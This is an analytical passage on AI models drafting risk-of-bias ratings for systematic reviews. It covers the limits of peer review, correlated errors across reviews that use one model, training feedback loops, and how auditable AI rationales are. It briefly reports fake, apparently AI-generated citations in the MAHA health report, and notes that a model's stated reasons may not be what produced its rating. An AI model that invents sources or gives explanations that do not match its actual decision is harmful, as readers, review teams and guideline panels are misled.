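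Published advice for peer reviewers sets a lower standard. *Optimal strategies to consider when peer reviewing a systematic review and meta-analysis* (2015) gives a missing risk-of-bias assessment as an example of a major problem to raise. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* (2023) recommends that editors have peer reviewers check whether the authors assessed each study's methods and robustness. A peer reviewer can confirm in a minute or two that an assessment exists, but this doesn't indicate whether it is right.

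Editors do notice some problems. *Ten tips for successful assessment of risk of bias in randomized trials* (2023) draws on reviews submitted to Cochrane in which the authors had misused RoB 2 or failed to explain their ratings. But an editor who would have sent back a rating with no explanation might accept one with a well-written AI rationale.

A recent audit in another field shows how much peer review can miss. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, 39 meta-analyses have reported substantial benefits from AI in education. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana, examined 14 of them and found impossible statistics, references to papers that don't exist and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. One of the underlying studies compared nursing students who had three hours a week of AI-supported teaching with students who had no sessions. O'Neill said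 some of the errors were apparent from the abstracts.

All 14 meta-analyses appeared in journals, including some from Springer Nature and Wiley. The audit is strong evidence that faulty syntheses can pass peer review, but it isn't evidence that AI appraisals do harm, because the meta-analyses were about AI and the audit didn't examine whether a model had appraised their studies. Beth Tipton, a meta-analysis expert who joined O'Neill's critique, thinks medicine is better protected than education because regulators and insurers examine the evidence again.

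### How long do errors last?

Errors can be corrected within days if outsiders can check them easily. In May 2025, the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" commission published a report on chronic disease in children that cited more than 500 sources. A week later, NOTUS's *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025) identified seven that didn't appear to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as first author of one, told NOTUS she hadn't written it, and the cited journal issue didn't contain it.

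The White House called the problems "formatting issues" and replaced all seven citations the same day, five of them with completely different references. The corrections introduced new errors, according to *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* (Dyer, 2025). The Washington Post found that several citations looked AI-generated, according to CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*, but the White House declined to say whether AI was involved.

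The case shows that invented sources can get into an official health document, though the report wasn't a systematic review and the case gives no direct evidence about appraisal. NOTUS also found subtler errors that took more work to expose. The report cited one review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric medicine. Looking up the title would have confirmed only that the review existed, but Joanne McKenzie, one of its statisticians, told the reporters that it hadn't studied therapy at all.

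Errors last longer when finding them takes expertise. Wang and Fan's paper, one of the education meta-analyses, reported that ChatGPT improved learning by 0.867 standard deviations, a large effect. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* identified numerous data extraction errors in it. The journal retracted the meta-analysis almost a year after publication, by which time hundreds of papers had cited it, according to Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*. The 14 meta-analyses that O'Neill audited have more than 3,000 citations between them and gain about 200 a month.

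A wrong risk-of-bias rating spreads less directly. A team that includes the same trial in a new review should appraise it again, so the old rating won't automatically carry over. But guideline panels and authors who cite the earlier review adopt its conclusion, and few will look at the ratings. The fourth claim is therefore more convincing for a review's conclusion than for individual ratings.

### What if many reviews use the same model?

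When several teams independently give a trial the same rating, readers can reasonably treat their agreement as confirmation. Suppose five teams each rate a trial's risk of bias as "low" or "high" and are right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. For a reader who initially thought both ratings equally likely, five ratings of "low" make the odds 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 1,024 to 1, that the risk is low. If all five teams instead accepted the same draft from a model that is also right 80% of the time, the odds are only 4 to 1, the same as with one team.

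In practice, teams would use different prompts and model versions and would correct some of the drafts, so their errors would overlap only partly. A standard formula for correlated measurements gives a rough idea of what their agreement is worth. For n reviews whose errors have correlation r:

equivalent number of independent reviews = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Reviews that rate the trial | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.2 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
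|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.6 | 2.0 |

If the errors in reviews have a correlation of 0.5, even 50 reviews provide no more evidence than two independent ones. These correlations are only illustrations, but the two models in Eicher and da Silva's review shared most of their errors, and most teams in Bastounis and colleagues' sample chose ChatGPT.

Reviews written by people aren't fully independent either, because they draw on the same published studies. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses on AI in education. Dozens of the meta-analyses had reported large average benefits, but they found severe publication bias, which could have inflated the results of all of them. Using the same AI model to rate those studies would add a second shared source of error.

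A shared model could also hide disputes between reviewers. Cochrane authors and the reviewers who worked with Huang and colleagues disagreed about trials in which patients knew their treatment and reported their own pain. If every team used the same model, the published ratings would all follow one interpretation, and appraisal would look more reliable even though nobody had settled the question.

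Errors might also feed back into later models. The developers of RobotReviewer and TRoB-1 trained them on published ratings. If future developers also train on published ratings, and some of these are uncorrected AI drafts, the new models will learn the old models' mistakes. Accuracy tests that use published reviews as the standard would then count those mistakes as correct.

Rubenstein (2026), in *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble*, makes a broader argument about AI tools that search and summarise research. In his model, a source's authority is proportional to its prestige multiplied by the chance that an AI tool brings it up:

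authority = chance of surfacing × prestige

If the tools already favour prestigious sources, prestige counts twice and attention concentrates on a few well-known papers. An error in one of those would reach more readers, while a sound review in a minor journal might go unnoticed. Rubenstein offers no data, but the idea could be tested by checking whether AI-assisted searches with weak safeguards cite a narrower range of sources than ordinary searches on the same question.

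A single discovery can fix many shared errors at once, which is an advantage over scattered human mistakes. If someone shows that a particular model version misjudges self-reported pain, every team that named that version knows which ratings to recheck. This works only if teams record the version, which is a practical reason to enforce the disclosure rules.

### Are reviews made without AI a better standard?

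Many systematic reviews are weak. Lunny and colleagues judged 73% of their 200 reviews to be of low or critically low quality on AMSTAR 2, and 81% to be at high risk of bias on ROBIS. Their sample wasn't drawn at random from the whole literature, and a single critical flaw is enough for a "low" rating on AMSTAR 2, so these figures don't mean most of the conclusions were wrong. But they undermine any comparison between flawed AI-assisted reviews and an ideal human one.

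Human ratings can be arbitrary or unexplained. *The judgement of biases included in the category "other bias"* (2019) found that Cochrane authors gave trials different ratings with the same explanation. Most of the reviews that Iheozor-Ejiofor and colleagues examined gave no explanation. An AI draft that gives a poor reason could be better than no explanation, because readers can at least see that the reason is poor.

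This is a good argument against banning AI from appraisal, but a less persuasive one for relaxing the checks, because AI also makes weak reviews easier to produce. Tipton told The Hechinger Report that she gets requests to review meta-analyses every day and can't accept them all. If teams can write reviews faster than experts can read them, a larger share of published reviews will have had little scrutiny, even if their average quality stays the same.

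### Does delay do more harm than a few wrong ratings?

Medical reviews typically take 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, even accelerated reviews were often out of date when they appeared, so doctors and officials made decisions without the latest evidence. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane told the magazine that the current way of working is "not sustainable", though she said there isn't enough evidence for a blanket roll-out of AI tools.

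AI could save a very large amount of time on some tasks. Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, discusses a test in which eight language models together took less than an hour to extract data that would have taken one person more than 6,500 hours. The models' accuracy was high for some variables and low for others.

Appraisal accounts for a small part of the delay in a typical review. Two people who each spend 30 minutes on each of 40 trials work 20 hours each, or half a working week. Screening abstracts takes the most time, according to The New Republic. Delay is therefore a much stronger reason to automate screening and extraction than to skip the checks on appraisals, except in reviews with hundreds of trials.

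A rough calculation shows what would have to be true for speed to be worth the risk. Suppose a wrong recommendation does as much harm per month as having no recommendation, and stays in place until the next update. The extra chance of a wrong recommendation that a panel should accept is then at most:

time saved / time until the next update

If AI brings a recommendation forward by one month and the next update is three years away, the limit is 1/36, or 2.8%. If it saves only a week, the limit is about 0.6%. Many wrong ratings don't change the guideline, so careful AI use might stay below these limits, but nobody seems to have measured the probability. The limit is lower for treatments that can cause serious harm, since recommending one wrongly may be worse than waiting. It is higher in an emergency when evidence goes out of date within weeks, because a wrong recommendation may not last as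 long.

### Are AI reasons easier to audit?

Readers could check AI judgements of study quality if review teams published the model's reasons. A model can write a reason and supply a quotation for every rating at almost no cost, whereas few human teams publish their reasons. Software that matches quotations to the study's text could help.

Critics often object that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its rating. The TRoB-1 model, for example, chose a rating first and explained it afterwards. This matters to anyone who wants to predict the model's next mistake, but less to an auditor, who only needs to know whether the cited passage exists and justifies the rating. Readers judge people's reasons in the same way, even though people also sometimes decide first and find their reasons later.

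A more serious difficulty is that models can change their ratings between runs, so an auditor who reruns a prompt may not get the draft that the reviewers saw. Auditors therefore need the kind of log that Zhang and Fu recommend.

Cochrane publishes risk-of-bias ratings and the reasons for them in uniformly formatted tables, so Barcot and colleagues could collect more than 10,000 ratings and comments with spreadsheet macros before people classified them. If review teams deposited their AI drafts in a similar format, other researchers could audit a model's judgements across hundreds of reviews and find mistakes that no single team would recognise as a pattern.
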